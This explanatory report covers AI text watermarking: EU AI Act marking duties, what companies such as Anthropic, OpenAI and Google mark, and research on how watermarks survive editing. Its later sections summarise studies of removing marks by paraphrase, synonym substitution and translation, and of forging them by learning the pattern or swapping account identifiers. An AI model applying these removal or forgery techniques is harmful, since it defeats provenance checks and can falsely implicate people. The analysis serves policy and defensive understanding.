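Working text watermarks existed by late 2022, but most companies left them out of their products until 2026, when EU law began to require machine-readable marks. Google was the main exception, adding SynthID-Text to the Gemini app and website in May 2024. According to InfoQ (2026), Google also published the code in a form that works with Hugging Face's software for running open models.

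OpenAI also had a watermark but did not add it to ChatGPT. In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the method was 99.9% effective, according to OpenAI's internal documents. In a company survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if OpenAI watermarked its text, although people worldwide strongly supported detection tools (Search Engine Journal). OpenAI confirmed that it had a method but said that rewording the text with another AI model could easily defeat it. It also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language.

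The 99.9% figure means little without the length of the texts and the false-positive rate. The survey result probably mattered more. If only one company watermarks its text, it may lose customers to competitors, but a law that binds them all removes most of this disadvantage. Without such a law, few companies acted. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed what leading companies marked. It listed only signed metadata on images for OpenAI and found no marking at all for some companies.

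### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. A provider is a company or other body, based anywhere in the world, that puts an AI system on the EU market, or into use there, under its own name.

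Article 50(2) requires technical solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but does not mention watermarks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers may use watermarks, metadata, logs or other techniques, alone or together. They must also supply a means of detection. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

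The Commission's reading leaves out a good deal of text:

- source code, which may include the comments in it
- single words, captions and labels
- messages that only other machines read
- an agent's reasoning and its browser actions
- some technical documents that stay inside a company

The duty also does not apply to standard editing or to changes that don't alter a text's substance. The Commission gives grammar correction and translation as examples. Summaries must be marked, and so must paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

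Anthropic therefore goes further than the Commission thinks necessary when it marks Claude's translations and code comments, probably for convenience. The server adds the watermark as it picks each token, and separating exempt tasks from the rest would take extra work and cause some errors.

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system professionally, to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A hidden watermark does not fulfil this duty. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that ordinary marketing and one-to-one messages to clients do not automatically count as matters of public interest.

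A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

### What changed on 2 December

An amendment to the AI Act gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Chatbots released after that had to mark their text from the start. The exception for older systems has now expired, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported on the day. Providers do not have to mark text that their systems generated before August.

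Anthropic's list of supported models shows the effect of the deadline. In a version from before 10 November, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each had only one of three kinds of mark, and Opus 3 was not listed. By 3 December, those four models had all three kinds, and Anthropic had added Opus 3 to the list. It is too early to judge how strictly national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the rule.

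### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) sets only general standards, so the Commission had independent experts write a code that turns them into specific measures. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission has judged it adequate, so a company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. The Commission expects them to compare those measures with the Code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

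The Code requires two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, for images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, which signatories must apply to plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark may be less reliable at this length than in very long texts, so they let companies restrict access to the detector.

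The threshold makes technical sense because short passages carry too little signal. But it leaves out most product reviews and social media posts, where mass-produced text can easily mislead people. The Guidelines' exemption for short output is narrower, since its examples are single words, captions and labels. The law may therefore require marking for a 100-word answer even though the Code does not, but a signatory can cite the Code to justify leaving it unmarked.

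Signatories also promise not to offer or promote tools for circumventing the marks. The Code requires providers to prohibit the intentional removal of metadata, but this provision does not mention watermarks, so the terms it requires do not bar a user from rewriting a watermarked paragraph. The law firm ArentFox Schiff overstates the requirement in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, where it writes that providers must forbid users to remove the watermark.

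Signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that someone with a suspicious text does not have to try each company's detector in turn. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists options including a shared detector and a readable "signpost" in the content indicating which detector to use. A signpost would be difficult to put in plain text, which has no place for one except in the words themselves.

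About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. These totals overstate how many companies have promised to mark their output, because only 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The rest, including the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, had signed only the section for deployers, which covers visible labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed as providers. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list, although the law applies to them too if they offer generative systems in the EU.

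### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It does not cover text. Legislators postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply.

China's labelling rules cover text and have applied since 1 September 2025. Services such as chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice at the beginning or end of the text, or at another suitable point. They must also put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. A provider may give a user a copy without the visible notice on request if it keeps a record for at least six months.

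The Chinese approach is better for ordinary readers because they can see a notice without a detector. But anyone who copies a paragraph into an email can leave out the notice, and the metadata stays in the original file. An EU-style watermark is copied along with the paragraph, although only someone with access to the right detector can find it.

### What each company marks

Anthropic has the broadest documented coverage. It marks text from 19 Claude models in all its products and everywhere it offers them. Text from all of these models except Opus 3 also carries the watermark when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no "durable way to scope it by region". Users cannot turn the watermark off.

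Developers who use six of the older models can weaken it, however. They are Haiku 4.5, two versions of Sonnet (4.5 and 4.6) and three of Opus (3, 4.5 and 4.6). Anthropic warns that their output may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes one of three settings from its default:

- temperature
- top_k, which restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens
- top_p, which restricts it to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p

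Lower values of these settings reduce entropy, leaving less randomness in which to embed the watermark. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them to about 0.84 and 0.16, so the entropy falls from 0.88 bits to 0.62. With a top_k of 1, it falls to zero. But reduced entropy cannot fully explain Anthropic's warning, which covers any change from the default, because a higher temperature increases entropy.

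OpenAI was more cautious. In August 2026 its help pages still described text marking as a goal, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, expected OpenAI to apply it worldwide. When OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October, it limited automatic marking to eligible output from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Rijo reported that this would begin within weeks, in time for the December deadline. OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and says views about its benefits are still developing.

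Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other companies' software, can opt in to text watermarking anywhere in the world, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. If a Spanish bank builds a chatbot on the API and offers it under its own name, the bank is the provider and must make sure that the text carries a mark. If its developers don't know about the option, the bank may break the law unintentionally. With Claude, the text would carry a watermark by default, though the bank would still be responsible for checking that this was enough to comply.

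Google signed the Code on 24 July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026), Google's head of EU government affairs, names Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the company's partners on SynthID, the family of watermarks that includes SynthID-Text. Sources differ on how much of Google's text carries the mark. Information Age writes that Google marks most of its AI-generated text, but the editing firm Vappingo mentions only the Gemini app and website, which would leave out text that developers generate through Google's API.

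Less is public about the other three companies. Mistral has described its own text watermark, TextOrca. A team at Meta developed TextSeal and TextSeal2, but the marks InfoQ reports in Meta's consumer products are for images. Microsoft hosts watermarked Claude models on its cloud platform. As a signatory, Microsoft has also committed to marking text from its own systems, but this doesn't show which Copilot products already do so.

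### Why images are easier

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials metadata to its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added a SynthID watermark to the pixels. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each makes up for a weakness in the other. The metadata can record how someone made and edited the image, but a screenshot removes it. The pixel watermark contains less information but is more likely to survive. An image also has far more room for a watermark than text does. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image contains about 3.1 million colour values, and a program can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. A short passage may have only 200 tokens, and changing any of them changes a word. This difference probably explains why OpenAI lets the public check images and audio for its marks but offered text checks to researchers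 first.

### The dispute of August 2026

Anthropic announced its watermark on 11 August in an update to its help pages, without a product announcement. Many users learned of it from other people's reports, and some were angry. Lawson (2026) asked the readers of an AI newsletter for their views in *Claude AI Watermark*, and the answers were split. Anthropic published a longer explanation on 14 August.

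Many of the complaints were about quality. ArentFox Schiff warned that a model would sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favoured it. This can happen in a single sentence, but a model without a watermark also draws words at random and sometimes picks the less precise one. With a distortion-free method such as SynthID-Text, less precise words are as common on average as they are without a watermark. Anthropic adds that the watermark cannot make Claude write a word that was not already a possible choice, such as "nubilous" for "overcast". Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse.

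The evidence mostly supports them. Google's test on Gemini users found no significant difference in ratings. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests, but gives no figures. The warning would be fair for red–green lists, which make unlikely words more common, so it is a reason to ask which method a company uses.

Other users feared that a detector would flag their own writing after Claude had corrected a few commas. Anthropic replied that the watermark is only in the words Claude chooses, so a light edit may leave too little to detect. This addresses the concern for proofreading but not for translation, where Claude chooses every word. The Commission exempts translation from the marking duty, apparently because the meaning is still the author's, but that doesn't help authors whose translations are marked anyway.

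This is the stigma OpenAI worried about in 2024. If readers treat every watermark as a sign of cheating or laziness, people working in a second language will suffer most. Anthropic stresses that the watermark contains nothing identifying a user or organisation, which should reassure people who feared that someone could trace a text to their account. Its reminder that a detection does not prove authorship may not help much, because a suspicious teacher or employer can ignore it.

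The technology blog Techdirt objected that the burden falls on honest users, who leave the watermark in place and risk a misunderstanding, while a determined deceiver can have another model rewrite the text. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but replies that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That reply works only if a person does the rewriting, because text rewritten by another AI is still AI-generated.

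Techdirt's objection is strong if watermarks are meant to stop skilled propagandists, but weaker if they are meant to catch careless ones, because many people who mass-produce text will not bother to disguise it. The law's effect therefore depends partly on how many deceivers are careless, which nobody has measured.

### Where text remains unmarked

A lot of AI-generated text will carry no watermark even if every signatory fully complies. Source code and passages under 200 tokens do not need one. OpenAI's automatic marking covers only the EU, so a ChatGPT user in Brazil or the United States can publish unmarked text that Europeans will read. The AI Act can apply to a provider outside the EU when people use its system's output in the EU, but the Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself.

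The largest gap is open-weight models, whose makers let anyone download the weights. In the methods that companies use, the watermark comes from the software that picks each token, not from the weights, and whoever runs the model controls that software. They can use the published SynthID-Text code to add a watermark, but they can also leave it out. A maker could try to train the model to produce the pattern without that software, but anyone able to retrain the weights could try to remove it.

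The law closes only part of this gap. The Commission says Article 50 covers complete AI systems under open-source licences but not models on their own. It only encourages the makers of those models to add marks. A company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model becomes a provider and must mark the text. If a hobbyist runs the same model at home and posts the results, the model's maker has no duty under Article 50, and the rules for deployers exempt purely personal use. A commercial spam operation would not be exempt, but it is unlikely to comply, and an authority would have trouble identifying the model it used.

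## How much editing does a text watermark survive?

A text watermark usually survives a few corrections, but a thorough paraphrase by another model can remove nearly all evidence of it. Between these extremes, the outcome depends heavily on the length of the text and on how many preceding tokens the key uses. Published results for the same kind of edit differ, in one case by a factor of about ten.

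### Why one edit destroys evidence from several tokens

Replacing a token destroys the evidence in that token and in the later tokens whose windows contain it, so with a window of h tokens, one replacement can affect the evidence from h + 1 tokens.

In the red–green example, a 200-token text has 90 green tokens, where chance would produce about 50, and its score is 6.5. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random positions, a token still provides evidence only if it and every token in its window are unchanged. For a window of h tokens, the probability of this is 0.75^(h+1). With a window of one token, the text keeps 0.75², or 56%, of its signal. The excess of 40 green tokens shrinks to 22.5, and the score falls to about 3.7.

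| Window | Signal left | Average score | Texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one green list throughout) | 75% | 4.9 | About 99% |
| One token | 56% | 3.7 | About 90% |
| Four tokens | 24% | 1.6 | About 23% |

This calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to be replaced, that each original token carried equal evidence, and that replacements are green only at the rate expected by chance. It also ignores insertions and deletions. Real edits tend to cluster, which damages the watermark less. If someone rewrites one block of 50 tokens in a 200-token text, then with a four-token window, 73% of the signal remains and the score is about 4.8.

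Evenly spaced edits do more damage. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) points out that changing every other token ruins detection for a scheme with a one-token window, because every surviving token then follows a changed one. The paper proposes using the same green list for every token and proves that this makes the watermark twice as robust to edits, but a fixed list is easier for outsiders to work out.

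### Light edits

In OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, detection fell steeply as words were changed. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to about 66%, according to press coverage cited in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026). Rijo reports that it dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words changed.

These figures are close to what the simple calculation predicts. If they all come from the same passages and a 1% false-positive rate, a detection rate that starts at 92% would fall to about 65% and 23% after the two edits with a window of two tokens, and to about 55% and 13% with a window of three.

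OpenAI's tests are the best available evidence about ChatGPT's watermark, although the company ran them itself. There are no equivalent tests of Claude's watermark. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of it in place but gives no detection rates. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that outside researchers have tested only with published code and small open models. Their results show which edits weaken the method but not how often Claude's watermark survives, because Anthropic has its own key, settings and detector, and its models may leave more or less room for a watermark than the models tested.

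Han, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one such test in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, with 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts, each 200 tokens long. For each kind of edit, they chose the threshold that best balanced missed texts against false positives. The false-positive rate therefore differs between rows, which makes the detection rates hard to compare. The last column of the table gives estimated detection rates at 1% false positives, assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions with equal spread.

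| Change | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts flagged | Detected at 1% false positives (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, 30% target | 98% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Synonyms, 70% target | 82% | 3.5% | 65% |
| Paraphrase, wording only | 92% | 12.5% | 60% |
| Paraphrase, wording and order | 89.5% | 23% | 35% |
| Into Japanese and back | 71.5% | 3% | 55% |
| Into French and back | 67.5% | 15.5% | 20% |
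| Into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% | 15% |

Without any edits, the detector found every marked text and flagged no unmarked ones.

Han and colleagues conclude that SynthID-Text strongly resists synonym substitution, but the substitution program probably changed far fewer words than its target. It filled each gap with the word that best fitted the sentence, which would often be the original word, and it stopped when it ran out of words to replace. If it had replaced 70% of the tokens, even a watermark with a one-token window would have kept only 9% of its signal.

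A study from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore points the other way, although it seems to reach a similar conclusion. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) edited the answers to 100 writing prompts and reported that synonyms removed SynthID-Text's watermark from only 11% of them. But they counted a watermark as removed only if the score fell below 0.5, roughly the average for unmarked text. No detector could use that threshold, because it would flag about half of all human writing.

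Their published averages allow a fairer estimate. Unmarked texts averaged 0.501 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would need a threshold of about 0.522. Marked texts averaged 0.563 before editing and 0.510 after the synonym replacement. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 9% of the edited texts would pass the threshold, compared with 99% in the test by Han and colleagues.

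Both studies aimed to replace up to 30% of words, but the Nanyang program probably replaced far more. It also raised the average number of grammatical errors from 2.3 to 24.4 per text, so a student would have to do a lot of repair work before handing in such an essay. Careful human editing would probably produce results between those of the two studies.

Ng and colleagues also tested the fixed green list. By the same estimate, about 84% of its texts would still be detectable after the synonym replacement. This fits the calculation above, since a fixed list has no window that an edit could change. However, the two watermarks may not have been equally strong before the edits.

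The third scheme tested hides a digital signature in the text, which anyone can check without a secret key. Every kind of edit removed the signature from every text. The signature depends on exact tokens, so a few changes can make it unreadable, while a statistical watermark fades gradually. Companies that want the public to be able to check their text without a shared key would have to solve this problem first.

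Such studies use different texts and thresholds, which makes them hard to combine and makes it hard to see how a watermark's design affects its robustness. To study that effect, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built WaterPark, a common test platform with ten watermarks and 12 removal attacks, described in *Watermark under Fire*.

### Mixing with human text

Pasting a marked passage into a longer document leaves every marked word intact, but the other words add random variation, which lowers the score. If the 200-token passage with a score of 6.5 is pasted into 2,000 tokens of human writing, the score for the whole document falls by a factor of √11, to about 2.0.

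Han and colleagues found that SynthID-Text's detector could barely distinguish this mixture from unmarked text. At its best threshold, it caught 99.5% of the mixed texts but also flagged 53% of the unmarked ones. Given one mixed and one unmarked text, it would rank the mixed one higher only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A company can largely fix this weakness in the detector by testing shorter stretches separately. The 2,200-token document contains 2,001 stretches of 200 tokens. The probability that an unmarked stretch has 90 or more green tokens is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the document is at most about 1.3 in a million. The detector could therefore find the pasted passage and show roughly where it is. Mixing is a much greater problem if the writer alternates marked and unmarked sentences, because then no long stretch is mostly marked.

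### Translation and paraphrase

Translation replaces every word, so the watermark disappears unless the translator adds a new one. Researchers usually test translation into another language and back, which restores some of the original wording. In Han and colleagues' tests, this round-trip translation damaged the watermark more than synonym replacement or light paraphrasing did.

How much translation damages a watermark depends on the translator. Han and colleagues translated texts with their own watermark, SynGuard, into Chinese and back. They detected the watermark in 68% of the texts after using a small open translation model, at a 7% false-positive rate, and in 92% after using a commercial service, at 5.8%. A better translator probably returns a text closer to the original. Results also vary between studies. For SynthID-Text and French, the Nanyang averages imply that a detector with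 a 1% false-positive rate would find about 60% of texts, three times Han and colleagues' estimate.

Paraphrasing ranges from changing a few phrases to rewriting every sentence. Han and colleagues call their stronger setting high in word variety, but they used 10 on a scale that runs to 100, so their result is weak evidence about a full rewrite. In the Nanyang study, the most effective paraphraser reduced the fixed green list's average score from 8.4 to 0.9. Ng and colleagues counted 23% of these texts as successful removals, but a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have missed about 94% of them. The paraphrases also had almost no grammatical errors, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect them.

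*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that watermarks remain detectable after people or models paraphrase the text, because paraphrases tend to preserve short sequences of the original words. But Hamamoto cites a Berkeley study, *Mark My Words*, in which a paraphrase by GPT-3.5 removed even the best watermark tested more than 60% of the time. Both results can be true because a long paraphrase may preserve enough fragments to reach the detection threshold when a short one does not. Current models write much better than GPT-3.5 and can depart further from the original wording without losing its meaning.

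### Could any watermark withstand a determined attacker?

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues prove that no watermark can withstand every attacker who can judge whether an altered text is still as good an answer and can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality. The attacker does not need to know the key or even the watermarking method.

In the proof, an attacker makes a long series of small random changes to the text and keeps only those that do not lower its quality. After enough changes, the text is effectively a random choice from a large set of good answers and no longer depends on the one the model wrote. It then matches the key no better than unmarked text does. A detector that still flagged it would also flag a lot of text that the model never produced.

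The first assumption is realistic for most everyday writing. Someone who cannot write a good cover letter can often recognise one, and an open model can also judge the quality. The assumption is weaker for specialist work, because someone who asks a model to analyse a drug interaction may not notice that a changed word has made the analysis wrong. But an attacker who doesn't care about accuracy, such as a spammer, only needs the text to look plausible.

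The second assumption requires that a series of small changes can turn the original answer into many other good ones without producing bad ones along the way. A supply of harmless synonyms is not enough. The assumption seems plausible for an essay, which can be changed one sentence at a time, but doubtful for a sonnet or a tightly worded contract, where one change may require several others. However, text with few acceptable alternatives also has low entropy and can carry only a weak watermark, so this exception does not help the defender much.

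The theorem does not show that removal is quick or easy, because it may take a very large number of changes. Goedecke (2026) makes a stronger claim in the title *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. This is nearly true for someone with a second capable model, since one rewrite is often enough. It is too strong for someone who wants to keep the original wording or has to check every change by hand. An attacker whose second model is as good as the first could also have it write the text from scratch, and no watermark on the first model could prevent that.

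### The limits of detection in heavily edited text

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee ask how much of a watermark has to survive for any detector to find it. They consider a text of n tokens and describe two quantities as powers of n:

- the share of positions that still carry the watermark, n^(−p), so a larger p means heavier editing
- the probability that the next token is not the model's favourite, n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text

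As n grows, detectors can find Gumbel-max's watermark if 2p + q < 1, and textGrain's if 2p + 2q < 1. Predictability, which q measures, therefore has twice the weight in textGrain's condition.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and q is 0.4, so the model gives about 2.5% probability to everything except the most likely token. textGrain then requires p < 0.1, which means about 40% of positions must still carry the watermark. Gumbel-max requires p < 0.3, or about 6% of positions. If the model spreads its probability more widely (q = 0), both methods need about 1%. These percentages only illustrate the formulas, which leave out constant factors that matter at any particular length.

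textGrain is at a disadvantage on text that is both predictable and heavily edited, such as a reworked technical manual. The difference should be small for an edited short story.

A company using Gumbel-max would also need a better detector to benefit. The usual detector adds up the scores of all tokens, which gives Gumbel-max the same limit as textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a detector that reaches the better limit by checking for unusually many high scores at several levels. It does not require an estimate of how much of the text someone has edited. OpenAI could also reduce textGrain's disadvantage by using more columns in its table, but the server would then do more computation for every token.

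### Longer texts and better detectors

Longer texts can compensate for moderate editing. The score is proportional to the surviving share of the signal and to the square root of the length, so if half the signal is lost, the detector needs four times as much text. In the example with a quarter of the tokens replaced, the detector would need about 630 tokens to restore the original score of 6.5 with a one-token window, and about 3,600 with a four-token window. A dissertation is long enough for this, but a product review is not. Extra length does not help if a rewrite removes the entire signal.

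A stricter limit on false positives leaves less room for editing. In *TTMARK*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated 200-token texts with a small Llama model and SynthID-Text. Even without edits, they detected only 71.8% of the texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 50.3% at 0.001%. They then watermarked pairs of tokens instead of single tokens, which uses the combined uncertainty of both choices. This raised detection to 87.5% and 73.2%.

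An inserted or deleted word can shift all the later pairs, so the detector compares the wrong tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore use a second detector that searches for the best alignment and subtracts a penalty for every token it skips. The search also gives unmarked text more chances to score well, so they set the threshold by running the same search on unmarked text.

The choice of detector also matters for SynthID-Text. The averaging detector gives every round of the tournament equal weight. In later rounds, more of the remaining candidates are the same token, so these rounds add less signal but just as much random variation. Once extra rounds add no signal, quadrupling the number of rounds would halve the score. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, prove that the average is vulnerable to added rounds and design an attack that exploits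 this. They also prove that the Bayesian detector, which products probably use, is more robust, so this attack may matter less in practice than ordinary paraphrasing.

Better detectors use more of the evidence that survives editing, but they cannot recover what an edit has destroyed. They would help most with mixed documents and light revisions, where much of the watermark remains.

### Watermarks tied to meaning

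A watermark can also base its random numbers on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens. A separate model converts that text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the server uses the list to decide which tokens to favour. Replacing "big" with "large" barely changes the list, so the tokens that follow keep most of their evidence of the watermark, though the replaced word may lose its own.

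SynGuard combines this method with SynthID-Text. After the paraphrase that changed both wording and order, Han and colleagues detected 90% of SynGuard texts at a 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, they would have detected roughly 75%, compared with 35% for SynthID-Text. For translation into Chinese and back with the small model, the estimates are about 35% for SynGuard and 15% for SynthID-Text. However, generation took about twice as long. SynGuard also changes the model's logits, so it is probably not distortion-free.

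Han and colleagues offer a proof that SynGuard's watermark survives any change that preserves meaning. The proof assumes that the replacement words will suit the watermark about as well as the originals. Similar contexts lead the server to favour similar words, but a paraphrase may use other words. Han and colleagues' own results also show large losses after translation.

This approach also has a limit, because a detector that flagged every way of expressing an idea would flag people who had the same idea independently. The watermark therefore has to depend on some choice beyond the meaning, and a sufficiently thorough rewrite can change that choice.

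### Uses for a fragile watermark

A watermark that catches mainly unedited text can still be useful where few people have a reason to disguise their text or where missing some does little harm. For example, an AI company could use one to filter its own output from the data it collects to train new models. People who post a chatbot's answer on a forum are not trying to defeat that filter, and it can remove many texts even if it misses the edited ones.

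A watermark can also help a platform estimate how much text comes from a certain model. If the platform corrects for false positives, the number of detections gives a minimum for that amount. This estimate could mislead if people start editing more, because detections would fall even if the amount of generated text stayed the same.

Watermarks are also reasonable for catching careless spam, because rewriting thousands of texts takes a spammer extra time or money, although the cost is falling as models become cheaper. Hamamoto reports that, according to Google's documentation, SynthID-Text is not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries.

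The case for using watermarks against cheating in schools is weaker. A detector may catch the many students who paste an answer unchanged. But it will miss students who know how to rewrite the text with another model, so the penalties would fall mainly on the least experienced cheats.

A watermark is least useful for showing that a person wrote a text. Suppose an essay has a 50% chance of having come from a watermarked model, and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate. If the detector catches 80% of unedited watermarked texts, a negative result lowers that chance to about 17%. If a quarter of the words have been changed and the detector catches only 17% of such texts, a negative result lowers it only to about 46%. A publisher that required every submission to test negative for a watermark would learn almost nothing about authors who had edited their text.

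## Can a watermark be forged, and what does a detection prove?

Forgery, or spoofing, means producing text that a detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. It can do more harm than removal because it creates false evidence, while text with its watermark removed looks like any other unmarked text and proves nothing about who wrote it. A forger could make a defamatory article appear to come from Claude, or make a rival's honest work look machine-written. Once people know that forgery is possible, someone caught with genuinely marked text can also claim the mark is fake.

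An attacker without the key can learn the watermark's pattern from many marked texts and write new text that follows it. Changing a few words in a marked text is often easier.

### Learning the pattern

Suppose a red–green watermark makes "grey" more likely after "and". Someone who collects thousands of marked texts will see "and grey" more often than in ordinary writing and can infer that the key favours it. *Watermark Stealing*, a 2024 paper by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, used such counts to build an approximate copy of the pattern, which another model could follow when generating text.

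Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, repeated that attack with 10,000 marked texts, fewer than the original method required. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector for a red–green watermark accepted only 6% to 19% of the forgeries. Their own method, which repeatedly updates its estimate of which preceding tokens matter, raised this to between 36% and 48%. Neither method worked well against SynthID-Text. In one test, the newer method's forgeries scored 0.505 on average, compared with 0.584 for genuine marked text and about 0.5 for unmarked text.

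A later attack, *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), needs much less data. It has a watermarked model rewrite 100 texts, then trains small models on the pairs of originals and rewrites. The training rewards word choices typical of the watermarked versions, as long as the meaning stays the same. The attacker needs neither the key nor a detector. Against a scheme called PF, 62% of one small model's paraphrases kept the original meaning and passed as watermarked, compared with 6% for an earlier method trained on 10,000 examples. PF was unusually hard for the earlier methods, and one of them reached 36% on the original red–green watermark, so *RLSpoofer*'s advantage may be smaller against other schemes.

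Huang and colleagues tested six schemes, but not SynthID-Text or textGrain. Those two are probably harder to learn because they use longer windows (four tokens in the versions that Dao and colleagues tested), and a given four-token sequence seldom recurs. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that attacks based on collected texts forged most texts when the window was two tokens long, but at most 3% when it was three. A longer window therefore defends well against this kind of forgery, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

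### Altering a marked text

Changing a genuine text takes no such preparation. An attacker could ask a model for a profile of a politician and change "cleared of fraud" to "convicted of fraud". In a 200-token text with a three-token window, replacing one token destroys the evidence in at most four tokens, or 2%. A score of 6.5 would fall to about 6.4. The detector would still correctly find the watermark, because the model wrote almost all of the text, but a reader would wrongly blame the model for the libel.

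If a watermark survives light editing, someone can change what a watermarked text says and the detector will still flag it. Milis and colleagues mention a recent proposal to add a second, fragile watermark under a separate key. If the robust mark is intact and the fragile one is damaged, somebody has edited the text. The detector still could not show whether the edit added a libel or corrected a typing error, so the company would need a copy of the original output to find out.

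Someone could frame a student without forging a watermark by having Claude paraphrase the student's essay and circulating the result under the student's name. Defences against forgery would not help because the watermark would be genuine, but the student's drafts might help show what the student actually wrote.

### Marks that identify an account

Some watermarks also carry a message, such as the number of the account that requested the text. Forging one of these can incriminate a particular person. In *Pin It on Anyone* (October 2026), Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda describe what they believe is the first attack that replaces the account number with one the attacker chooses.

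A simple watermark can encode the user's account number as a string of bits. For each token, a secret key selects one of those bits and splits the vocabulary in half. The bit's value determines which half the model favours. An attacker with several accounts can check whether the model favours the same half for two of them, which reveals whether they have the same bit at the hidden position. The attacker can use these comparisons to work out which half the model would favour for another person's account, then paraphrase text to match that account's watermark.

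The attacker needs enough accounts to tell the positions apart. Each account after the first adds one yes-or-no comparison, so distinguishing all 32 positions of a 32-bit number takes at least six accounts (2⁵ = 32). Batorski and colleagues tested five watermarking methods on four models and report that, with enough accounts, they could change the message in almost all cases, although some schemes were resistant. The attacker also needs the model's probabilities without the watermark. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model, but for a closed one the attacker would probably have to be an insider.

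The simplest protection is to leave identities out of the watermark. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a user. If so, a forger could make text falsely appear to come from Claude but could not use the mark to link that text to a particular customer.

### Who should be able to run the detector?

A public detector would let a reader check a suspicious article and an accused student check an essay, but it would also let attackers test their work. Companies usually give this risk as the reason for keeping detectors private, but Milis and colleagues say nobody had measured how much an attacker gains. They measured this for Gumbel-max with two keys, using a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

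| Attacker's access | Removal by paraphrase | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no answers | 92.9% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

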